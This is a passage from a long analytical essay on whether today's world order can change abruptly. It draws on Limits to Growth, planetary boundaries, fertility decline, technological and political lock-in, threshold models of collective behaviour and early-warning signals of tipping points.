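Two later studies compared the model with what had happened since. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Gaya Herrington, 2021) found that the data best matched two scenarios, one with plentiful resources and the other with very rapid technological progress. Growth stops within a decade or two in both, but a collapse follows in the plentiful-resources scenario and only a moderate decline in the technology scenario. *Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (Nebel and colleagues, 2023) adjusted the model's parameters to fit recent data. Most of the peaks were then higher and came a few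 years later, but the model still produced overshoot and collapse.

A scenario's good fit so far is weak evidence about what comes next, because the scenarios look much alike while everything is still growing. Herrington's two best-matching scenarios, for example, are similar up to now but diverge later. Refitting the parameters cannot show what comes next either if the model leaves out some way societies respond to scarcity.

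Its critics say it leaves out substitution. Naudé gives the example of fertiliser. Farmers once depended on manure, and in the nineteenth century on guano from Peru, which was valuable enough to fight wars over. Between 1908 and 1913, Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed a way to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. By one estimate, that process fed 48% of the world's people in 2008. Deaths from famine fell from about 50 per 100,000 people per decade in the 1960s to 0.5 in the 2010s, although the biologist Paul Ehrlich had predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s.

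Murphy answers that one such rescue does not guarantee another, and that nobody has found a new source of energy in the past fifty years. But known sources can improve a great deal. Solar panels are an old invention, yet they now cost a small fraction of what they did when the report came out. Substitution has worked often enough that the model's dates deserve little confidence. The model's warning about delay is harder to dismiss, because a substitute can help only if people look for it in time.

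Naudé accepts the history of substitution but still thinks a collapse is inevitable. He argues that neither cleaner growth nor a deliberately smaller economy will bring humanity back within the planet's limits. He suggests managing the collapse so that it does less harm and clears away obsolete structures. A new kind of economy could follow, as different from today's as industry was from hunting and gathering.

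### Planetary boundaries

Synthetic fertiliser lifted a limit on food production but put pressure on an environmental one. Farmers now add about 165 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, according to Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), and what the crops cannot absorb pollutes air, soil and water. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) tracks nitrogen in its yearly assessment of the Earth's condition.

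The researchers identify nine processes that keep the planet stable, such as the climate and the water cycle. A planetary boundary is the limit of what they consider safe for one of these processes. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* explains that they measure each process with one or two indicators, 13 in all. Their reference point is the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years of fairly steady conditions in which people developed farming and cities.

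PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) found that humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. Four are in the high-risk zone: climate change, the loss of species and ecosystems, the flow of nutrients such as nitrogen, and the release of synthetic substances. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidity are in a zone of increasing risk. Pressure on all seven is at a record level, according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026).

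Crossing a boundary increases the risk of large, self-reinforcing changes that may be irreversible. Miljö & Utveckling's *Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord* stresses in its account of the assessment that disaster does not necessarily follow at once. The atmosphere contains 426 parts per million of carbon dioxide, well above the boundary of 350, and the industrial economy still works.

The land's uptake of carbon shows how that might happen. Land and sea together have absorbed about half of humanity's carbon dioxide emissions since industrialisation. The amount absorbed by land, not counting emissions from changes in land use, has been roughly flat since about 2000. If droughts and fires weakened this uptake further, the same emissions would cause more warming, which could bring more droughts and fires.

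The assessment is good evidence that present pressures cannot keep rising for centuries without large changes to the planet, but it gives no date for the end of any institution. No farming civilisation has lived in conditions outside the Holocene range, but such civilisations would not necessarily fail in them. People already farm in a wide range of climates, and rich societies can build sea walls, breed new crops and import food. Adaptation would be harder if harvests failed in many exporting countries at the same time.

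States can also reduce the pressure without giving up the rest of the order. Rival states agreed to ban the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and growth continued. The ozone layer has been recovering since then, although Down To Earth notes that the recovery has slowed. Replacing fossil fuels is a much larger task, because they power most of the world economy, whereas the banned chemicals had a few specific uses.

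### Falling fertility

The newer worry is that there will be too few people, rather than too many, as Malthus and Ehrlich feared. The average number of children per woman has fallen from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, dpa-AFX reports. The population is still growing because large generations have reached childbearing age. The United Nations currently forecasts that it will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

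The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect world population to peak much earlier, at about nine billion around 2056. In *Terra Incognita* they analysed data since 1950 for 236 countries and territories. Fertility was in long-term decline in 219 of them, with no sign of levelling off in any. They estimate that a stable population needs about 2.2 children per woman, and that the world probably fell below that level in 2026.

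The decline in fertility has spread beyond rich countries. Thailand is at 0.87 children per woman and Colombia at 1.01, according to PLN-Pskov's *Рождаемость в мире впервые опустилась ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*. Mexico's rate of 1.51 is lower than that of white non-Hispanic women in the United States, though Mexico's income per person is only about 28% of the American level.

These projections have changed quickly. When Baum and colleagues outlined status quo trajectories in 2019, they used a United Nations forecast that gave a 95% chance of between roughly 9.5 and 13.5 billion people in 2100. If the population peaks at nine billion in 2056, it will be below that range in 2100.

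Sustained low fertility would transform the world within centuries. Suppose the average settled at 1.5 children per woman and the replacement rate stayed at 2.2. Each generation would be about 68% as large as the one before, and nine billion people would become fewer than one billion in six generations, or about 180 years. That calculation assumes no group keeps having large families. If some did, and their children did the same, they would make up a growing share of the population and the decline would eventually stop.

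Over the next few decades, ageing will matter more than total population. There will be fewer workers to support each pensioner. This strains public finances, but it has not brought down any of the governments already dealing with it. The demographer Frank Swiaczny told dpa-AFX that education, selective immigration and higher productivity, including through automation and AI, could partly make up for the missing workers. Immigration only moves workers between countries, so it can help one country but not the world as a whole.

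A shrinking population would also have fewer researchers, so new ideas might come more slowly. If ideas drive growth, as Naudé argues, this slowdown would push the world towards the stagnation Karnofsky describes. Machines that could do the research would remove that constraint, but they could also set off the explosion he describes.

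## Why the present order resists rapid change

Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous climate change, yet fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy. Some people profit from keeping things as they are. But a system can resist change even when most people in it would prefer a different one, because each person's best choice depends on what others have already chosen, built or written into law.

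### Increasing returns

A technology has increasing returns to adoption if it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. The first telephone was useless until there was a second. Early users of a new engine also discover its faults, so later buyers get a better one. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modelled how chance can decide which of two such technologies takes over a market.

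In the model, people arrive one at a time, and each must choose technology A or technology B and keep it. There are two types of people, equally common, who arrive in random order. R-agents have a natural preference for A and S-agents for B. Their payoffs also rise with the number of people who have already made the same choice, *n*_A or *n*_B:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | *a*_R + *r n*_A | *b*_R + *r n*_B |
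| S-agent | *a*_S + *s n*_A | *b*_S + *s n*_B |

At first everyone follows their own taste, so R-agents choose A and S-agents choose B. A's lead, *d* = *n*_A − *n*_B, rises by one when an R-agent arrives and falls by one when an S-agent does, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. But S-agents will also choose A once *d* exceeds (*b*_S − *a*_S)/*s*, and R-agents will also choose B once *d* falls below −(*a*_R − *b*_R)/*r*.

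Suppose each person's preferred technology starts with a payoff of 20 and the other with 9, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 to its payoff. S-agents, who prefer B, switch to A once it is six adopters ahead. Everyone then chooses A, and its lead keeps growing. If B gets six ahead, everyone chooses B instead. Before either happens, the lead changes as if by coin toss, and it must eventually reach one of these limits, after 36 adopters on average. If A is ahead by *x*, its chance of winning is (*x* + 6)/12, which is 50% at the start and 75% once A leads by three.

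An observer who knew everyone's tastes could predict that one technology would win but not which one. This would be different under diminishing returns, as with hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites. People would then drift towards whichever technology was behind, and in the model the market would settle near an even split whatever happened early on. Arthur (1983) noted in an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, that both technologies can also survive if the gains from popularity eventually level off.

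The winner need not be the better technology. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter would get a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B, but B's payoff rises faster and overtakes A's after 30 adoptions. People who look only at today's payoffs all choose A, so B never reaches 30 adoptions.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that this assumes very short-sighted people. Buyers who knew the payoffs and expected plenty of others to follow would choose B from the start. Someone who owned B could also pay the first adopters to take it and recover the money from later ones. In their example, which uses Arthur's payoffs, two sites compete to attract firms. With 100 firms expected, the owner of site B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on inducements, while the owner of site A could spend only 1,450. A market therefore stays with the worse option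 only if somebody knows enough to see the mistake but nobody can profit by correcting it.

That objection is strong where somebody owns the better option and can pay the first adopters, then charge the rest. It has less force for a world order, because nobody can patent a system of government and do the same with countries. The European Union has come closest, by offering money and market access to countries that accept its rules.

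### The keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces how QWERTY became the standard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his early machine because its typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Remington's mechanics largely finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States still had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers had designs without typebars, which didn't need Sholes's arrangement, and the main row of one of their keyboards held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

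Touch typing, which appeared late in that decade, determined which layout became standard. Its first practitioners used Remington's QWERTY layout. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew them, and typists learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. Other manufacturers adopted the layout because they could rearrange their keys cheaply, whereas typists could not easily retrain. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

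David also cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which reportedly found that retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival keyboard would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. If that were true, offices had wasted money for decades by not retraining their typists.

QWERTY probably isn't inferior to the Dvorak keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that it is. Their later article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), set out the faults of a Navy report that had favoured Dvorak. In the Navy's experiment, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak went from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75%, while 18 who had extra training on QWERTY gained 28%. But the report used the first and last test scores for the Dvorak group, and averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the early tests cut the measured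 QWERTY gain almost in half. A later investigator said that August Dvorak, who owned the patent, had run the experiment himself. The US government began its own trial in 1956 and decided within months to keep QWERTY, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

Liebowitz and Margolis think people confuse three claims about path dependence. The first is that an early choice can have a lasting result that is as good as any other. The second is that people can come to regret the result, though nobody could have known better at the time. The third is that the result can be worse than a feasible alternative, even though the information to see this was available. They regard only the third claim as a challenge to ordinary economics, and they doubt it is often true. David later replied, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, that the critics had misjudged what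 path dependence implies for policy.

The QWERTY keyboard layout has lasted for over a century, and it could have done so even if it were only as good as its rivals, because switching would take effort and bring no benefit. The more important question is how much better a challenger has to be. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, people will abandon a standard when the benefit is clearly worth the trouble of switching, and the history of video recorders supports this. Sony's Betamax came out first, in 1975, and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS overtook it within months of its American launch because its tapes could record for longer. This counts against *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, which still lists VHS as an inferior format that won through lock-in.

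Nuclear power looks more like Arthur's model. Light-water reactors dominate despite their reputation as an inferior design, and Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) attributes this largely to the US Navy, which developed them for submarines. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, light water was too far ahead. A household can replace a video recorder after a few years, but a new reactor design may take decades and billions of dollars to catch up. Much of the present order is similarly slow and expensive to replace.

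### What people have already built

Unruh's *Understanding Carbon Lock-In* (2000) describes how dependence on fossil fuels grew step by step. Cars created a demand for roads, and governments built them, often with money from fuel taxes. People then moved to suburbs where they needed a car. Universities trained engineers for the industry, and its firms and unions acquired political influence. Anyone introducing a better engine would have to fit it into this system or replace the system.

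Old equipment also has a cost advantage. The money spent on building a power station is gone whether or not the station runs, so clean power will replace it only when the full cost of a new plant falls below the cost of running the old one. Suppose a coal station costs $35 per megawatt-hour to run, and a new solar plant with batteries would cost $45 including construction. The owner will keep burning coal, even if a new coal station would cost $80 and not be worth building.

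Committed emissions are the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release if it runs for its normal lifetime. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2022 that existing fossil-fuel infrastructure would emit about 660 billion tonnes without further controls, and that planned projects would bring the total to 850 billion. Scenarios that hold warming to about 1.5°C allow about 510 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards. The world has since emitted roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so much of that allowance has already been used.

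The estimate assumes that nobody closes a plant early, however, so "committed" is too strong. Britain got about two fifths of its electricity from coal in 2012 but shut its last coal-fired power station in 2024, because a carbon price, cheap gas and new wind farms had made the old stations too expensive to run. Existing plants delay change until conditions pass a certain point, and then the change can be quick.

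### Why politics is harder to change than markets

The political scientist Paul Pierson applied the idea of increasing returns to government in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He expected political institutions to be even harder to change than technologies.

One reason is that politics is collective and usually compulsory. A citizen who dislikes the tax code cannot switch to another the way a customer can switch telephone brands. She has to obey it until enough other people agree to change it, and she has little reason to spend time on a campaign that will probably turn out the same way without her.

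People who hold political power can also use it to stay in power. A party that wins an election may redraw districts, appoint judges and choose who gets public money, all of which help it to win again. Firms have less of this advantage, because they can lower their prices but cannot ordinarily outlaw their competitors.

Failure is also harder to see in politics than in business. A company that makes bad shoes loses sales, but if a school reform disappoints, people can blame the teachers, the budget, the parents or the reform, and may still be arguing at the next election. Politicians have little to gain from improvements that will come after they have left office.

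People who write constitutions often make them hard to change so that their opponents cannot undo the work later. Three quarters of the fifty American states must ratify an amendment to the US Constitution, so any thirteen can block one. The thirteen least populous together have less than 5% of the country's population. International rules can be stricter still. An amendment to the United Nations Charter needs the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council, so none of them can lose its veto without agreeing to it.

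A government can change a great deal while its formal rules change little. Americans have amended their constitution only 27 times, but their federal government now runs pensions, regulates medicines and keeps a large standing army, mostly through ordinary laws and new interpretations of the constitution. Pierson's argument applies best to rules that decide who holds power, because the people who would have to change those rules benefit from them.

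### Why nobody can leave alone

Railways can be stuck with a poor track gauge for the same reason that Swedish drivers stayed on the left. A company that changed gauge alone could no longer run its trains on its neighbours' lines. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* explains that keeping the old technology is a Nash equilibrium unless the new one is worth the switching cost to someone who adopts it alone. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing while the others do not, though all of them might be better off if they changed together.

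Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967 by setting a date for everyone to change. An agreed date is enough when no one gains by keeping to the old rule after the others have switched. Climate policy is more difficult, because a country can gain by staying out even after the others have acted.

Suppose fifty similar countries could each cut their emissions at a cost of $10 billion. Each country's cut prevents $50 billion of damage, spread evenly, so every country gains $1 billion from it. A country that acts alone therefore loses $9 billion. If all fifty act, each gets $50 billion of benefits for its $10 billion and is $40 billion better off. But any one of them could then stop paying, keep $49 billion of benefits and come out $9 billion further ahead. An agreed date won't solve this unless the countries can also punish those who cheat, for example with a tariff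 on their exports.

In military competition, a state that disarms alone saves money but may lose a war, so rivals can go on building weapons that all of them would prefer not to have. States have no common authority over them, and this makes the other features of the present order harder to change.

### Fourteen traps

Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of the polycrisis*, tried to list the harmful paths on which humanity as a whole may be stuck. They call them "Anthropocene traps", after the proposed name for the age in which people dominate the planet. A trap starts with something useful, such as antibiotics, which doctors and farmers adopted because they worked. Poor monitoring hid the spread of resistant bacteria, and by the time the danger was clear, whole health systems could not do without the drugs.

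The work took place at the Stockholm Resilience Centre between 2020 and 2022. Twenty-eight staff answered a questionnaire about what drives global change. After a series of seminars, ten participants proposed traps, which were narrowed to fourteen in two half-day workshops. To qualify, a trap had to have begun as a useful adaptation, to harm human well-being worldwide or be suspected of doing so in future, and to have some mechanism that makes it harder to leave.

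Three of the researchers, with help from the rest, then judged how far each trap had developed. They used four phases: a new practice begins, it spreads, its harm stays hidden, and the trap closes. They put twelve of the fourteen traps in an advanced phase, including dependence on fossil-fuel infrastructure, the pursuit of growth for its own sake, international division, and weapons that could destroy civilisation. The two at an earlier stage were increasingly autonomous technology and the loss of local social ties. The team also judged how each trap affects each of the others, and thought that 45% of these effects made the other trap worse and only 3% eased it.

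The figure of twelve is less exact than it sounds. The team placed eight traps firmly in the last phase and four somewhere between hidden harm and closure. They often used a single indicator for a very broad problem, and the people who proposed the traps also helped score them. The team listed only problems that had a trapping mechanism, so it is no surprise that the listed problems look hard to escape.

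A better test would include problems that the world went on to solve. Before governments banned them, ozone-destroying chemicals were useful, widespread and harmful in ways that people had been slow to notice, so they might have scored as badly as several of the fourteen. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues describe the assessment as a first step and invite others to scrutinise it. It is a good guide to how problems might reinforce one another, but it does not measure how likely any of them is to last another fifty years.

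### The slow factory

Even a technology that everyone wants can take decades to change how people work. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David looked at how American factories adopted the electric motor. Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and their share did not reach half until about 1920.

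A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. At first, owners who bought an electric motor often used it to turn the same shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This required new buildings, new skills and some years of experiment, and it made no sense to scrap a sound factory before it wore out. Productivity in American manufacturing rose sharply only in the 1920s.

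AI is spreading through business quickly by that standard, but its effects on output lag behind. The share of American firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, half of all firms would be using AI in a little under five years. But a firm counts as a user long before it has reorganised its work, so the comparison with factory horsepower makes AI's progress look faster than it is.

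McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The figure had been 27% a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

The gap is clearest in software, where AI has helped most. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Besides writing the code, somebody has to decide what to build, test it and find people who want it, and these slower steps may hold back the whole process.

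The history of the electric motor suggests that such gaps will close as firms rebuild their work around AI, perhaps over a decade or two. The comparison could mislead us, because a motor could not redesign the factory around itself, whereas AI might eventually plan and carry out some of the reorganisation. The evidence so far shows slow effects from tools that people still have to fit into human organisations, so it is a weaker guide to systems that could replace the organisation.

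### Small pushes and large ones

Most of this evidence is about modest or gradual pressure, such as a slightly better keyboard, a carbon target, or a new tool in an old office. It does not show that the present order would also withstand a large shock.

Arthur's model shows why. With the earlier numbers and A leading by 1,000 adopters, an R-agent gets 2,011 more from A than from B, and an S-agent gets 1,989 more. A subsidy of 1,500 for everyone who chooses B would change nobody's choice, however long the government kept it up. A subsidy of 2,100 would make everyone choose B. After 1,006 more adopters, B would be six ahead and the market would be locked in to it, so the government could stop paying. With a subsidy of 2,000, only S-agents would switch at first, and chance would decide which technology won. Arthur warned that subsidies in such markets put policy on a "razor-edge", since small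 ones fail and large ones drive out the technology that was ahead. A reformer who had tried every subsidy up to 1,500 might wrongly conclude that A was permanent.

Large pushes can also remove the obstacles to change. American factories built more than three million cars in 1941. The government halted civilian production early in 1942, and the same companies were soon making tanks and aircraft. They still had just as much invested in car plants, and none would have converted alone, but the government could pay for the conversion and order every firm to take part. War can also destroy old factories and equipment or bring down the people who benefit from old rules. The Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires had survived decades of unrest and attempted reform, and all four ended between 1917 and 1922.

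Resistance to change may even make a break more abrupt. From 2011 the Swiss central bank stopped the franc from rising above a fixed value against the euro. The exchange rate barely moved for months at a time, so its daily movements made it look exceptionally safe even as the pressure on it grew. In January 2015 the bank gave up the limit, and the franc rose by more than a tenth in a day. Pressure on a political order can also go unseen if people conceal their opposition until they see others revolt.

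Some things that are hard to change can survive large shocks as well as small ones. In 2020 the pandemic closed borders, offices and schools across most of the world, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels fell by about 5%. People then went back to work with the same power stations, cars and laws in place, and within two years emissions had returned to their earlier level.

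## What a phase shift would be

In a phase shift, the change reinforces itself, and removing the original cause doesn't bring the old configuration back. The pandemic did not cause one, although it changed daily life faster than most laws do.

### Ice and societies

The idea comes from phase transitions in physics, in which a substance abruptly changes how it is organised. Water cooled from 20°C to 1°C is still a liquid, but if it is cooled a little further, it turns to ice. The same molecules settle into a new arrangement, because each one's position depends on its neighbours.

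Some of this carries over to societies. Steady pressure can have little effect for a long time and then a large one, and a whole system can reorganise because its parts respond to one another, even if no part has changed much. Two states can also be possible under the same conditions. Very pure water, for example, can stay liquid far below 0°C until something starts a crystal, and then it freezes almost at once.

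Other parts of the analogy with physics do not carry over to civilisations. Physicists know what to measure and can freeze the same water a thousand times, but nobody can rerun history. A glass of water holds nearly 10^25 identical molecules, so individual accidents average out. The world has about two hundred states and 8.3 billion people, who differ from one another, see trouble coming and may act to prevent it. Ice also melts as soon as it warms up, whereas a civilisational phase shift is by definition hard to reverse. Because physics does not identify which variable will jump or what feedback will drive it, anyone who claims that civilisation is near a phase shift has to name them.

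### Two stable states

The standard model of an abrupt shift is a single equation:

dx/dt = *a* + *x* − *x*³.

Here *x* is the state of the system. It might measure how far a country has moved from an old way of running its economy (negative values) to a new one (positive values). The left-hand side is the rate at which *x* changes, and *a* is the outside pressure towards the new way. The term *x* is positive feedback, which drives the system away from zero, and −*x*³ is negative feedback, which limits how far it goes.

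With no pressure, the system can rest at −1 or at +1. It could also balance at 0, but only like a pencil on its point. Suppose it starts in the old state and the pressure slowly rises:

| Pressure *a* | Where the old state rests | Sudden push needed to tip it | Rate at which small disturbances fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | 0.67 | 1.32 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
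| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 0.39 | no longer exists | none | – |

The old state hardly moves at first, but at *a* = 0.385 it disappears, and *x* jumps from about −0.58 to about 1.15. That value of *a* is the threshold, at which a small further push produces a large change.

Reducing the pressure to 0.38 does not undo the jump, and removing it entirely leaves the system at +1. The system jumps back only when the pressure reaches −0.385, which is as strong as the pressure that caused the jump but in the opposite direction. This is hysteresis, which means that the system does not return to its old state when the cause of the change is removed. Between −0.385 and 0.385, both states are possible, and the system's past determines which one it is in.

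A sudden shock to *x* can also tip the system before the pressure reaches its threshold. The shock has to be large when the pressure is low, but at *a* = 0.38 one a ninth as large is enough. An assassination may therefore cause a diplomatic quarrel in one decade and a world war in another. So it is often fruitless to argue over whether a revolution came from long-term strains or from the event that set it off.

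Nobody has measured *a* or *x* for a world order. The equation makes the claim precise, but it gives no reason to believe that civilisation has two stable states.

### The crowd in the square

One reason to expect such jumps in societies is that people often wait to see what others do. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people milling around in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he or she joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99.

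The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 are rioting.

If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

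The general rule is short. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of the crowd rioting at step *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose thresholds are *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)],

and the riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the original crowd that happens at 100%, and in the altered one at 1%. We therefore can't judge how close a society is to upheaval from how content its average member is, or from how calm it looks.

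The riot depends on a single person only because everyone follows an exact rule. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relaxed this assumption in simulations. If *L* per cent of the group is already active, someone with threshold *T* joins with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(*m*(*T* − *L*))).

With *m* = 0.2, a person whose threshold is one point too high still joins 45% of the time, and a person whose threshold is ten points too high joins 12% of the time. A gap of one person will then rarely stop the riot. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness in individuals made the group's behaviour easier to predict, and that this randomness could start a cascade in a group with too few instigators. So what happens to a large society probably doesn't depend on one cautious citizen, although it can still depend on how thresholds are spread through the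 population.

### Hidden dissent

The economist Timur Kuran added that people may conceal what they want, which he called preference falsification. Under a dictatorship, a citizen who hates the government may still hang its flag in the window, because her neighbours do and the police notice who doesn't. Everyone then sees a street full of flags and overestimates the government's support. Neither the police nor the opposition can know the distribution of thresholds.

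Kuran used this in *Now Out of Never* (1991) to explain the revolutions in eastern Europe in 1989. In Leipzig, people had begun to march on Monday evenings. About 70,000 turned out on 9 October, and the security forces let them pass. Two weeks later the crowd was well over 200,000, and on 9 November the Berlin Wall opened. About three quarters of East Germans surveyed some months later said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

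The Soviet Union had also signalled that it would no longer send tanks to save its allies, which made protest less risky for everyone. In the equation's terms, pressure had been building and the marches supplied the push. The change was hard to undo, partly because people who had seen their neighbours in the street could not go back to believing they were alone.

The theory is a convincing explanation of why revolts come as a surprise, but it is weak at predicting them, because a quiet country might have a lot of hidden dissent or very little. If analysts infer the dissent only from the revolt, no calm country can count as evidence against the theory. Survey researchers can partly get around this problem by asking people how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones, so that nobody has to reveal a particular opinion.

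### How large a minority has to be

Historical cases cannot show where a threshold lies, because nobody can rerun a revolution with a different number of dissidents. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, varied the number of dissidents in small online groups. They recruited 194 people and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs. Both partners saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Players saw only their own pair's choices, yet every group soon settled on one name.

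The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In each of five trials, the confederates made up less than 25% of one group and between 25% and 31% of the other.

In the groups with fewer confederates, on average, only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with more confederates, minorities of 25% to 27% won over 72% to 100% of the ordinary players, and the minority of 31% won over all of them. In one trial, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

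The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the threshold in this game lies between the two. This fits a simple model in which people choose whichever name would have worked best in their last dozen or so encounters. The model's threshold for large groups is 24.3%. Longer memories raise it, but it stays well below half.

The experiment is good evidence that such thresholds exist, but poor evidence that a quarter of any population can change its institutions. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure, and earlier estimates ran from 10% to 40%. The players had no attachment to a name and lost nothing once everybody had switched, whereas a ruling party loses power. A state can also arrest people who push for change, but nobody could arrest the confederates. The experiment resembles a change in manners or language much more than the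 overthrow of a state.

### Early warning

Even if societies have thresholds, it has been hard to tell when one is near. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, attribute this to a lack of experimental data. The most popular general method is to look for critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches a threshold.

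The last column of the table shows why this happens in the model. With no pressure, a disturbance fades at a rate of 2, so half of it is gone after 0.35 units of time. At *a* = 0.38 the rate is 0.19, and losing half takes about 3.6 units. The effects of small shocks therefore accumulate, because new ones arrive before the system has absorbed the earlier ones. If random shocks stay the same size, the variance of *x* grows about tenfold. Each reading also becomes more like the one before, with the correlation between readings one time unit apart rising from 0.14 to 0.83. An analyst can look for rising variance and rising correlation without knowing the equation.

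The method has worked in nature. The ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake and left a neighbouring lake alone. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. But results are much worse when researchers have to rely on existing records. In 2023 Duncan O'Brien and colleagues tested a range of indicators on plankton data from lakes around the world and found that most did no better than chance.

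Finance offers some of the best social data, with daily prices over many decades. In 2016 Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues examined three American and two European stock indices and found no critical slowing down before major crashes. Prices did become more variable, which may be a useful sign of risk, but bigger outside shocks would also cause this, so it does not show that a market is near a threshold.

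Warnings are also easy to find in hindsight. The ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated populations that were not approaching any threshold, then picked out the ones that had collapsed by chance. Those records often seemed to contain warning signs. A historian who studies only fallen empires could likewise see warning signs where there were none.

When an event is rare, an even larger share of alarms are false. Suppose phase shifts occur in one decade out of fifty, and an indicator detects 80% of them but also goes off in 10% of quiet decades. In 500 decades it would give 8 true alarms and 49 false ones, so about 14% of its alarms would be correct.

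Some shifts would give no warning. A sudden shock can tip a system that still recovers quickly from small disturbances. Governments may also suppress the fluctuations analysts look for, as the Swiss central bank did when it held down the franc. The absence of statistical warning signs therefore does little to rule out a shift, and their presence is only weak evidence that one is coming.

### Growth, collapse and slow change

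Many large changes are not phase shifts. People may produce far more while power and institutions stay as they were. Hanson's "growth modes", for example, divide history by how fast the economy doubles, and that rate does not determine who rules.

Collapse is a loss of population, wealth or organisation, and it may be temporary. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in about five years, but monarchy, the Church and village life survived, and the population eventually recovered. A collapse is also a phase shift if the society that remains sustains itself in a new form, such as a farming world that can't restart industry. A phase shift can also happen without collapse, as when industrialisation made societies richer and more complex.

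A long transition can be just as profound but has no jump. In the simpler equation dx/dt = *a* − *x*, the system always settles at *x* = *a*. Doubling the pressure *a* doubles the change, and removing the pressure reverses it. An ageing population may transform a country in this gradual way.

Whether a change is "rapid" depends on what it is compared with. Farming took nearly three thousand years to spread from Greece to Britain, which is slow by political standards but quick compared with the hundreds of thousands of years people had spent foraging. For today's world order, the useful comparison is how quickly institutions can adapt. Governments have many chances to adjust to a change that takes two centuries, but one that takes ten years may leave them with outdated laws.

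The scope of a change matters too. The revolutions of 1989 replaced eastern Europe's rulers, institutions and economic system, so they were a phase shift for that region but not for the world, which still had many competing states and industrial technology.

### Past revolutions as feedback cycles

Lenton and Scheffer (2023), in *Spread of the cycles*, argue that self-reinforcing feedback drove four human revolutions: the use of fire, farming, complex states and industry. Their account of farming is the most precise because it distinguishes a threshold that people can cross back over from one that they cannot.

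Early farmers often got less food for their effort than foragers did. But as foragers became more numerous, wild food grew scarcer and an extra hour of foraging brought in less. At some population density, planting a few crops as well became worthwhile. That step was reversible, and some societies did go back to foraging.

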